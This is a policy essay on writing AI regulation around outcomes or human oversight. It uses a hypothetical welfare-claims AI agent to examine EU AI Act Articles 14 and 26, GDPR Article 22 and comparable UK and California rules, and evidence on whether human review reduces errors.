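# Writing AI rules around outcomes instead of assumed human involvement

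## The kinds of rule, and the requirement of human oversight

Laws and regulations on artificial intelligence often require a person to review, approve or be able to stop what an AI system does. Suppose an AI agent decides 100,000 welfare claims a year for a public agency, about 400 each working day, under a rule that "a person must meaningfully review each decision". The agent collects the claimant's records, checks them against the conditions for the benefit, writes to the claimant if a document is missing, and decides whether to pay. A caseworker then opens the case and approves or changes the decision before the agency sends the payment or refusal letter.

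The agency is hypothetical, but its rule closely resembles real legislation. A bill that the New York State Senate published in 2024 barred state agencies from using automated decision-making systems to deliver public assistance unless the system was "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". Unlike the benefits rule, which applies the review to every decision, the bill applied it to the system. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, the governor signed the bill and then signed amendments to it on 14 February 2025, so the 2024 wording is an example of drafting, not a guide to current law.

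### Oversight, the loop and the agent

*Human oversight*, the broad legal term, means that people can monitor, understand, override or stop an AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Human in the loop* is a narrower term, meaning that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. An official who watches the agent's decisions on a dashboard and can halt it provides oversight without being in the loop. The benefits rule, as the agency applies it, puts a caseworker in the loop 400 times a day.

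The AI Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops or commissions a system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Here the software company that sells the agent is the provider, and the agency is the deployer.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, with little human involvement between the steps. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe three features that agents add to the language models on which they run. The user sets the goal, but the agent picks the means and changes them as new information comes in. It can recruit other AI systems and call on software tools. And it acts on outside systems directly, for instance by making a payment. (Readers who go to the paper should know that it reserves "deployer" for firms in the middle of the supply chain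 and calls the agency in this example a "user".)

Many offices previously used a scoring tool that reads a claim and gives one recommendation, such as "probably ineligible", before a caseworker reads the file and decides. The caseworker has one point at which to disagree with the recommendation. Reed and colleagues argue that such tools do not change who is legally responsible, because a human makes the final decision, at least in theory, but they add that people may come to rubber-stamp the recommendations. Agents are harder to fit into existing regulatory approaches, because regulators designed them on the assumption that humans exercise control.

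The review rule is meant to make the agent an adviser again. The agent's decisions take effect only after a caseworker agrees, so formally a human still makes the decision. But the rule applies only to the last step. For example, the agent might ask a claimant for a bank statement, allow ten days, and treat silence as a failure to cooperate. Those choices would shape the case before the caseworker opened it.

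### Means and ends, micro and macro

A classification that regulators use in fields far from AI helps show what sort of rule this is. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, based it on two distinctions. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report by a committee that advised the US government on hazardous industries, adopts both.

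One distinction is between means and ends. A rule about means requires an action, such as fitting a device, keeping documents or inspecting equipment at set intervals, while a rule about ends requires a result and leaves the action to the regulated party. The other distinction, between micro and macro, is where the rule applies on the chain of causes. A micro rule targets one contributor to a harm, and a macro rule directs the regulated party to the whole problem. American car regulation has examples of both. Hundreds of federal standards deal with separate contributors to crashes and injuries, such as lighting and braking. For fuel economy, the same regulator requires only that a manufacturer's fleet reach a specified average, and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer.

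Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of rule. The ordinary examples in the table come from the National Academies, and the last column has four versions of the benefits rule.

| Kind of rule | What it commands | Ordinary example | For the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard (micro, means) | A particular action or device | Install a particular type of valve | Have a person review each decision |
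| Performance standard (micro, ends) | A result at some point on the way to the harm | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels | Keep wrong decisions below a set share of all decisions |
| Management-based rule (macro, means) | Planning and management directed at the whole problem | Establish and execute a safety management programme | Study how the agent could wrong claimants, plan against it, act on the plan and revise it |
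| General duty (macro, ends) | Avoidance of the final harm | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Leave no eligible person without support, and pay compensation on failure |

Design standards are also called prescriptive rules. A general duty looks least like regulation in the everyday sense, because it prescribes no precautions and the authorities mostly enforce it after someone has been harmed. It can still change behaviour beforehand. For example, a building's owner who fears a lawsuit may have cleaners put out wet-floor signs even if no rule requires them.

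Existing AI law already mixes these kinds of rule. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) classify several provisions of the EU's AI Act. Two are prescriptive: Article 10 sets a mandatory standard for the statistical properties of the data that developers of certain systems may use in training, and Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring by governments. Article 9 is management-based, requiring a risk management system for high-risk AI that runs as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the AI system's life. Their example of a performance standard comes from cars, where an AI-assisted braking system can take the same test as any other brake. They doubt that regulators can easily write such tests for general-purpose models, because the uses vary too much. The benefits agent seems to me to fit neither case exactly, since it runs on a general-purpose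 model but does one well-defined job. For testing purposes, the job probably matters more.

Liability law supplies the general duty for AI, as it does for most things. But Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a failed machine depends on whether the user could foresee the risk and what precautions the user took. This limit matters with agents because an agent's choice of means can be hard to foresee.

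Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI, and they say that such rules demand human oversight. By this they mostly mean managers and engineers monitoring a system through its training, testing and use. That is a different job from approving hundreds of individual claims a day, so a drafter who borrows the phrase "human oversight" should specify which job the rule requires.

### A design standard whose prescribed part is a person

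The benefits rule belongs in the first row of the table. It requires an action at one point in the process but sets no level of accuracy, speed or fairness for the resulting decisions. Like a rule about valves, it prescribes a component, in this case a caseworker.

This affects what counts as a breach. If caseworkers open and consider every file, their agency has complied even if one decision in five is wrong. A neighbouring agency that lets its AI agent decide alone has broken the rule 100,000 times, though nearly all its decisions are right.

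The word "meaningfully" makes the rule slightly more about results, but it mainly changes how precise the rule is, which is a separate matter from whether the rule sets means or ends. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, illustrate precision with plants beside a railway line. A rule can require that vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both set a result, but the looser wording gives the railway less guidance and gives both the railway and the inspector more discretion. Design standards vary in the same way. A duty to use "monitoring technology" is looser than a duty to fit a named sensor, and a duty of "meaningful review" is looser than a duty to spend ten minutes on each file and record a reason. All four duties are easy to write, but only the more precise ones are easy to inspect.

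Drafters of engineering rules can also require a part and specify how it must perform. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter of the 2018 report, gives the example of a duty to install pressure relief valves that activate at a stated pressure. The benefits rule requires a reviewer but doesn't specify how many of the agent's errors the reviewer should catch.

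The same chapter explains that before prescribing any means, a regulator needs to understand the hazard, the remedy, what the technology can do and how the regulated firms operate. Without that knowledge, the regulator has no grounds for confidence that the prescribed action will work. When a rule prescribes a person's involvement, the regulator also needs to know about people. The benefits rule depends on several *human assumptions*, which are unstated beliefs about what a person will see, know, have time for or be able to do.

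### What "outcome-based" can mean

Calling for an "outcome-based" rule instead leaves the kind of rule unclear, because the term has no settled meaning. The National Academies list it in one chapter as a common name for a general duty and in another as a name for performance standards. "Performance-based" is also ambiguous. It appears twice in their list of common labels, once for performance standards and once for management-based rules.

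The second of those uses causes confusion, because a management-based rule requires no particular result. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes "performance-based" as a mislabel for such rules, which require firms to run a management system but not to show, say, a fall in the risk of major accidents. Yet in 2002 the US Office of Pipeline Safety described its new rule on pipeline integrity as "written using a performance-based approach", as quoted by Coglianese and Nash. The National Academies class the American integrity rules as management-based because operators must draw up and run a programme for controlling their risks. A minister who announced "outcome-based" regulation of AI and then required every deployer to keep a risk plan would be making the same mistake.

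Even true performance standards seldom directly regulate the harm that prompted them. To prevent cancer and neurological illness, American power plants must keep their mercury emissions under a certain number of pounds per unit of energy. Regulators chose to limit emissions because they can measure them in the stack and understand how mercury gets from there to people. Other standards are much further removed from the harm. To prevent drowning, British rules for offshore platforms require lifeboat places for 150 percent of the workers on board, which is a result only in a loose sense.

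A standard for the benefits agency would work like the mercury limit. The harm is that someone who qualifies for support goes without it and falls behind on the rent, or that public money goes to people who do not qualify. A cap on the share of wrong decisions limits the errors that lead to these harms, rather than the harms themselves. Unless the drafter weights the errors, a refusal that costs a claimant £5 counts the same as one that leads to the loss of a home. So a drafter asked to regulate "outcomes" still faces the main task, which is to choose what to measure between the agent's decision and its effects on the claimant's life.

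### When only one means will do

Performance standards appeal to people because they let the regulated party choose how to comply, but the extent of that freedom depends on how many ways of complying exist. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, told two US pipeline safety committees that where a required end "can only be achieved in one way", requiring the end gives no more flexibility than requiring the means. The National Academies give an example involving diesel engines. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its tailpipe limits by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine manufacturers had to adopt catalytic converters, the only available means of meeting it. In a 1988 case against General Motors, discussed by the Mercatus Center, an American court similarly observed that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs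 little from a rule that cars must have lights. The Mercatus Center replies that the court lacked imagination, since something other than lights may one day prove cheaper.

The same reply applies to the benefits agency. Suppose the legislature replaces the review rule with a 2 percent cap on wrong decisions, and the agency can currently meet the cap only by having caseworkers reread every file. For now, the agency works as it did under the old rule, except that it must also measure its errors. But if a better agent, or a second system that checks the first, later meets the cap without caseworkers, the agency can change its method without asking permission. Under the review rule, it would need a waiver or an amendment. The legislature could also have kept the review rule and added an *equivalence clause*, which allows another method if the agency shows that it works at least as well, although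 someone would then have to judge the agency's evidence.

A rule can sound like it is about results and still require a human. For example, software can never satisfy the rule "Every claimant must have had the chance to persuade a human being."

A drafter has to decide clause by clause whether a rule should name the person or the result, because one statute can hold rules of all four kinds. The safety regulators in the National Academies' case studies used a mix of them in every country. General enthusiasm for performance standards is not enough to settle the choice, since Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, judged the reasons behind it "largely theoretical and conjectural". The choice depends largely on why the legislature wanted a caseworker. If the caseworker is there to catch the agent's mistakes, the legislature could require fewer mistakes without mentioning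 caseworkers. If the legislature believes that a claimant has a right to another human being's judgement, even a very low error rate will not satisfy that right.

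## Finding what a rule assumes about people

The verbs in a clause are the best guide to what it assumes about people. "Review", "understand", "interpret", "decide", "override" and "stop" all need a person, who can do them only under certain conditions. AI policy is full of such verbs. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how policy recommendations, industry guidelines and product interfaces urge users to "audit", "review" and "double-check" AI output, although the mechanisms users would need are "virtually absent". They add that people rarely, if ever, ask whether appropriate oversight of a given system is possible. Drafters can ask whether people could do what a clause requires of them before it becomes law.

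### The reading procedure

Start by underlining every verb that needs a person. Some hide inside nouns ("subject to human oversight" contains the verb "oversee"), and a clause under which decisions "shall be reviewed" omits the reviewer altogether. Next to each verb, write down what must be true for it to work. Six conditions cover most clauses:

1. A distinct decision exists, which someone could point to in the records.
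2. Someone sees it before it takes effect.
3. That person has time to consider it.
4. That person knows enough to tell a good decision from a bad one.
5. That person has the authority to change it, in practice as well as on paper.
6. That person has the means to reverse it, which requires a control that works and effects that someone can still undo.

The next step is to find, for each condition, the provision that obliges somebody to make it true. If no provision does, the clause depends on an assumption about people. The last step is to rewrite that assumption as a statement about the particular system, specific enough that evidence could contradict it. "Reviewers have enough time" is too vague to check, but a manager can find out whether each caseworker has at least ten minutes per claim, even on the busiest day of the month.

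The benefits rule, "a person must meaningfully review each decision", has only one such verb, "review". Its drafter probably pictured one decision per claim, whether to pay or refuse it. The agency's routine has a caseworker step in before that decision, but not before the agent's earlier choices, such as the deadline it sets for a bank statement.

The rule doesn't set a staffing level, so the time for each review can vary. One caseworker working a seven-hour day would have about a minute for each of the 400 claims, while twenty caseworkers would have 21 minutes per claim. Both comply unless a court interprets "meaningfully" as requiring a minimum review time.

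A caseworker's knowledge of a case depends on the file. The caseworker can check whether the agent misread a payslip by comparing the payslip with the agent's summary, but if the agent never asked for a second payslip, the file may contain no sign that one exists.

Authority is often weaker than it looks. Suppose a caseworker can approve the agent's decision with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to change it. The caseworker has the authority the rule requires, but the signature requirement gives them a good reason not to use it. The sixth condition causes the least trouble here, because the agency can choose not to send a letter.

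Finding an assumption does not show that it is false. The drafter may have good evidence for it, or may turn it into a requirement by, say, capping the number of files per caseworker.

### Articles 14 and 26, phrase by phrase

In the European Union, the benefits agent would be a high-risk system, because Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for public assistance. Two articles would then govern its oversight. Article 14 sets out how the provider must build the system, and Article 26 sets out how the deployer must use it. The table applies the procedure to their main phrases, taken from the *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages of the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

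| Phrase | What must be true for it to work | Who must make it true |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1): "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" | People can follow what the system does while it is running | The provider, through design and interface tools |
| 14(4)(a): "properly understand" its capacities and limitations, and "duly monitor" it | Someone knows the limitations, and malfunctions show up in what the overseer sees | The provider |
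| 14(4)(b): "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output | Awareness of the tendency changes how people decide | The provider must enable the awareness; neither article requires evidence that it helps |
| 14(4)(c): "correctly interpret" the output | The output reflects the real grounds of the decision | The provider |
| 14(4)(d): "disregard, override or reverse the output" | A distinct output exists, and the overseer learns of it while a change still helps | The provider supplies the control; neither article mentions time |
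| 14(4)(e): "intervene", or "interrupt" with a stop button | Someone notices trouble as it happens, and the system has a safe state in which to halt | The provider supplies the button |
| 14(5): "separately verified and confirmed" by two people | The second person makes a fresh judgement instead of following the first | The provider identifies the measures; the deployer may not act without both people |
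| 26(2): "assign human oversight" to people with competence, training, authority and support | The deployer employs enough such people | The deployer |
| 26(5): "monitor the operation" on the basis of the instructions for use | The instructions tell the deployer what to look for | The deployer, as far as the provider's instructions go |

The articles barely cover two of the six conditions. Neither mentions the overseer's time. The "necessary support" in Article 26(2) might include it, but an agency with one caseworker could argue that support means a help desk. Only Article 14(5) requires people to act before an output has consequences. It requires two people to check the results of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but lets EU or national law waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.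 Any other high-risk system may act first and leave the overseer to reverse the result.

The provider must make it possible for the overseer to understand the system, and the deployer must choose competent overseers. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the provider often builds on another company's model, and that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough for hands-on oversight. The software company that sells the benefits agent may therefore be unable to explain why the agent refused a claim.

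The deployer's obligations have also become slightly lighter. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since an amendment in July 2026, it has required only measures that support its development, and it expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the "necessary competence", but firms may interpret this loosely. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who holds the post and perhaps how much authority comes with it, but little about the other conditions.

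#### Who has to carry out the oversight

Gardhouse and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the two articles. They argue that providers must design for oversight and instruct deployers in it, but that deployers do not have to put the measures into practice. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Their duty to monitor requires only passive observation, and suspending the system when it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their only explicit duty about oversight itself is to assign it to competent people. Gardhouse and colleagues find it hard to justify requiring so little of deployers, since they are closest to what the system does in the world.

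It is probably safer to say that the Act barely obliges deployers to carry out oversight than to say that it does not oblige them at all. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions. Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", a phrase that makes little sense if they may ignore those measures.

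Suppose the software company's manual recommends that a caseworker read every refusal, but the agency instead trains two officials, gives them a dashboard and the power to halt the agent, and keeps the logs. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the agency may have done everything Article 26 requires. On the stricter reading, it has broken Article 26(1) by not following the manual. Either way, the amount of human review depends largely on the manual, and a software company that sells an agent by promising lower staff costs has little commercial reason to write a demanding one.

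### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Courts and regulators have not yet had to settle such disputes, because neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date EU legislators passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. It did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but it postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

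- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that Annex III lists, including decisions on public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which Annex I lists.

If a system reached the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The benefits agency could therefore buy its agent in 2027 and have no obligations under Article 26 until August 2030, as long as the design does not change significantly. That condition may be hard to meet if the provider replaces the agent's underlying language model every few months, depending on what regulators treat as a significant change.

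The legislators' main reasons for the delay were that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Oversight is among the subjects that still lack a standard. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reported in April that the draft covering it, prEN 18229-1, had not yet gone out for public comment and that the European standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. They also found that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. These will help drafters, but the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge that such guidelines do not bind anyone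 and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Rules that apply when the person is absent

Article 14 and the benefits rule make human involvement a *duty*, so if nobody oversees the system, somebody has broken the law. Other rules use the person's absence as a *trigger*. They allow an organisation to decide with or without a human, but attach protections, or a ban, to decisions made without one. The reading procedure works for both kinds of rule, but a false assumption has different effects. If review is only nominal, an organisation under a duty rule complies on paper and its other duties continue, while an organisation under a trigger rule may escape the rule entirely.

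The best-known trigger is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

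These protections depend on the word "solely". Read literally, it would let a caseworker remove all of them with one click. EU data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. They require human review to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard covers the fourth and fifth conditions in the list but does not specify how long a reviewer should take.

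In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for the likelihood that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. On that view, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

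Under the judgment, the distinct decision required by the first condition may therefore come before a human signs, if the later step adds little. A claimant could use the same reasoning against the benefits agency by arguing that the agent's recommendation is the real decision because caseworkers nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA sent its score to a separate company, and it is less certain that the reasoning extends to a reviewer inside the same organisation. The evidence could also be hard to interpret, because caseworkers who agree with the agent 99.5 percent of the time may be approving its recommendations without reading them, or the agent may be very good.

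Drafters should check that the wording of Article 22 is still current before they borrow it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article in a separate omnibus on data law. The new version would list when solely automated decisions are permitted instead of starting from a right not to face them, but it would still apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated.

Britain has already replaced its copy of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may specify by regulation when involvement is or isn't meaningful. The definition also matters less under the Act, which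 allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. An organisation that shows meaningful involvement doesn't have to provide these safeguards.

California's definition is the most detailed. The state's privacy regulator completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, must comply from 1 January 2027. They must give notice beforehand, explain their use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business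 uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

This is close to the list of six conditions, and a drafter could do worse than copy it. It still leaves out time. A lender could train its staff to read the scores, give them written authority to overrule the system and set a pace of a minute per application. If it persuades the regulator that a minute is enough to "analyse" a file, the regulations no longer cover the system, and the applicants lose the notice, the explanation and the opt-out. The regulator would have to prove that the analysis was not real, mostly from the lender's own records. (The benefits agency could not use this route,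 since the regulations apply to businesses and not to public bodies.)

Once the AI Act's rules apply, an agency in the EU could cite the same caseworkers both as evidence of the oversight the Act demands and as the reason Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect its claimants. Both claims would be weaker if the caseworkers spent only a minute on each file, but a claimant would need the agency's logs to prove that.

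The AI Act mostly avoids this problem in classifying systems as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose and so "has no effect on high-risk classification". An agency therefore can't take its agent out of the high-risk category by adding a caseworker. But at least one rule in the Act does depend on human involvement. When police use facial recognition on recorded footage, Article 26(10) bars decisions with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of the system. The article does not define "solely", so the ban could depend on how much an officer does between the match and the arrest.

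The simplest way for a drafter to protect everyone affected is to attach the protections to the decision's effect, for example to every refusal of a benefit, whoever or whatever made it. If the trigger has to remain, the law can at least require the organisation to prove that its reviewers were really involved.

### How far "effective" oversight goes

Article 14 is considerably more flexible than the benefits rule, and its supporters can object to reading it as merely a requirement to involve a person. It requires oversight to be effective and to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseer's abilities in Article 14(4) need only be provided "as appropriate and proportionate". Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 but also describe it as functional and relatively non-prescriptive.

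This flexibility solves some problems. Outside biometric identification, nobody has to approve every output. The benefits agent's provider could have caseworkers read all refusals and a sample of approvals, and could program the agent to pause if refusals suddenly rise. Some measures need nobody's attention. The recital that explains Article 14, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls where appropriate for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". For example, a fixed limit that prevents the agent from refusing a claim over a missing document for the first 30 days would work just as well with no caseworker available.

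The word "effectively" also gives a regulator an argument that the benefits rule lacks. If a trial showed that overseers almost never stopped a wrong refusal, the provider would struggle to defend its design, even if the overseers had opened every file.

But "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies only the list in Article 14(4). It does not qualify Article 14(1), which requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system. A provider can therefore choose the form of human oversight but can't omit it. Even if a second AI system caught more of the agent's errors than any caseworker does, the provider could offer it only as a tool for the human overseer, not as a replacement. Article 14 is loosely worded and states its purpose, but it remains a design standard because it requires a person to be able to oversee the system.

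It also lacks a measure of effectiveness, such as what share of bad decisions an overseer should catch or how quickly someone should be able to halt the system. The coming standard may fill part of this gap. Until then, two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same dashboard, and a regulator would have no agreed test for deciding which was right.

The list itself contains other assumptions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14(4) assumes people can understand a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, which they call naive for AI agents. How far these assumptions fail depends on the agent. An agent that processes benefit claims is easy enough to halt, but it is not easy to reverse a refusal after the claimant has lost a tenancy.

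The article also addresses whether people are able to oversee an agent, not whether they actually do. A provider that delivers an agent with a clear dashboard, a working stop button and a careful manual can make a good case on the day of sale that people can effectively oversee it, without knowing whether the agency will assign twenty caseworkers to the job or one.

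## Stating what the human is for, and checking whether review achieves it

How many caseworkers the agency needs depends on what they are for, which the benefits rule does not specify. They might be there to catch the agent's mistakes, to explain refusals to claimants, or to answer for each decision. These jobs need different powers, and a person who is there only to take the blame may need none. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who gives reasons needs insight into the system's decision but not the power to change it.

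### Nine reasons for wanting a person

According to Crootof and colleagues, even policymakers who deliberately put a person in the loop rarely say what the person should achieve. They offer an illustrative list of nine roles and note that one person often fills several at once. The examples in the table are mostly theirs. The last two columns further sort the roles by whether a drafter could replace the person with a measurable result.

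| Role | Example | Measurable as a result? | For the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the output | Staff check a computer's accusations of benefit fraud | Mostly | A cap on wrong decisions, overall and for each group of claimants |
| Coping with emergencies | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive | Yes | Time from a fault to a safe halt, tested in drills |
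| Slowing things down | A person must approve each high-frequency trade | Yes | A minimum wait before a refusal takes effect |
| Keeping people in work | A doctors' association promotes AI that assists doctors instead of replacing them | Yes | A number of caseworker posts |
| Linking the system to its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details into software and explains the result | Yes | The share of claimants who manage to complete a claim |
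| Giving reasons | Someone explains a refusal of parole, so that the prisoner can decide whether to contest it | In part | Reasons that match the real grounds and that claimants understand |
| Bearing responsibility | A doctor has the final say over software's advice and answers for the treatment | In part | Compensation for wrong refusals within a set time |
| Respecting dignity | A judge, and not an algorithm, passes sentence | Not in its strong form | None |
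| Showing that somebody has done something | A reviewer's presence reassures the public about automation | No | None |

There are three kinds of correction, and some are harder to measure than others. For factual errors, such as a misread payslip, the agency can have experts decide a sample of claims again and count the differences. For bias, the drafter must first say which differences between groups count as unfair. The third kind is tailoring a decision to circumstances the system did not consider. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that assumes a Jehovah's Witness can have a blood transfusion. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might waive a deadline for a claimant who was in hospital. Two experts could disagree about whether that was right, so a drafter can measure how often a panel agrees with such decisions but not how often they are correct.

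Some of the measurable roles don't need a person. If the purpose is to slow refusals down, a timer that holds each letter for 48 hours will do so more reliably than a caseworker. Jobs are also easy to count, but Crootof and colleagues warn that people who want to protect jobs often present their aim as accuracy. That framing hides an option from the legislature, which could address a real concern about accuracy by requiring better software.

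Reasons and responsibility are each only partly measurable. An inspector can test whether the reasons in a refusal letter match the agent's actual grounds for the decision. But a decision may also seem more legitimate simply because a human gave the reasons, whether or not they are accurate, and the inspector's test doesn't measure that effect. A statute can specify who pays for a wrong refusal, and a regulator can check that they pay, but no measurement establishes whether a particular caseworker deserves the blame.

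On the strong view of dignity, a human decision shows respect because a human makes it, so no result could take its place. On the weaker view, the human matters because of what he or she does, such as listening to the claimant's side of the story, and the drafter can then look for a measure of that. (A role can be worth keeping even if nobody can measure it.)

Drafters can write the purpose into the clause. "A caseworker must review each refusal in order to reduce the share of wrong refusals" is hardly longer than the original benefits rule, but it lets a court or auditor ask whether the review works. Legislators who don't want to choose the human's role can require the provider or deployer to declare it. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter supervision for well-defended declarations and penalties for evasive ones.

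The AI Act leaves much of the human's purpose to inference. Crootof and colleagues infer a mixture of corrective and dignitary aims from the oversight article in the draft Act. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto ask why EU technology law in general needs a human at a given point and what the benchmark is. They suggest decision quality and error rates as possible benchmarks. Both suit the corrective role, which researchers have tested most.

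### Does adding a person reduce mistakes?

Michigan provides a natural comparison of fraud accusations made with and without human review. Its unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues describe it, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit put the error rate at 93 percent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the accusations were wrong.

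Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the reviewers may have halved the error rate or may have received easier cases. Either way, a 44 percent error rate is terrible. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination. It could have kept that promise while still accusing innocent people nearly half the time.

Controlled experiments give a better test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well humans alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They expressed the resulting 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means that one arrangement beat the other by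 half a standard deviation.

Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the humans or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An agency that wants to justify buying software would cite the first figure, but a legislature deciding whether to add a caseworker to an agent needs to compare the pair with the agent alone. The combination did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

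One experiment in the collection shows both effects with the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, the humans 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but the humans scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a caseworker who decides claims less accurately than the agent is also likely to misjudge which of the agent's decisions to change.

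These experiments resemble the benefits rule in one important way, because a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in over 95 percent of the human-AI systems. But many of the participants were crowdworkers or students, and the scores usually treated all mistakes alike. A caseworker may be worth the expense even if they catch only the few refusals that would make someone lose their home. Results also varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any one office.

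The 2024 analysis mostly covers older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The new collection has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and hardly overlaps with the old one, but it shows the same pattern. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, humans with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Dropping the outlying experiments reduces that loss to −0.20.

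The automated method seems to have worked reasonably well. A checking agent from a different model family agreed with 90 percent of a sample of screening decisions and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. But the collection includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of them probably used models that had been surpassed by the time of the analysis. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, more cases will fall into the category where human involvement did harm in 2024.

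The update offers some encouragement to drafters who want to keep people involved. Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only an association because the experiments also differed in other ways. The benefits rule, which has the caseworker repeat a judgement the agent has already made, could instead give the agent the arithmetic and the caseworker the questions about hardship. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over humans alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

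### Discrimination, automation bias and its opposite

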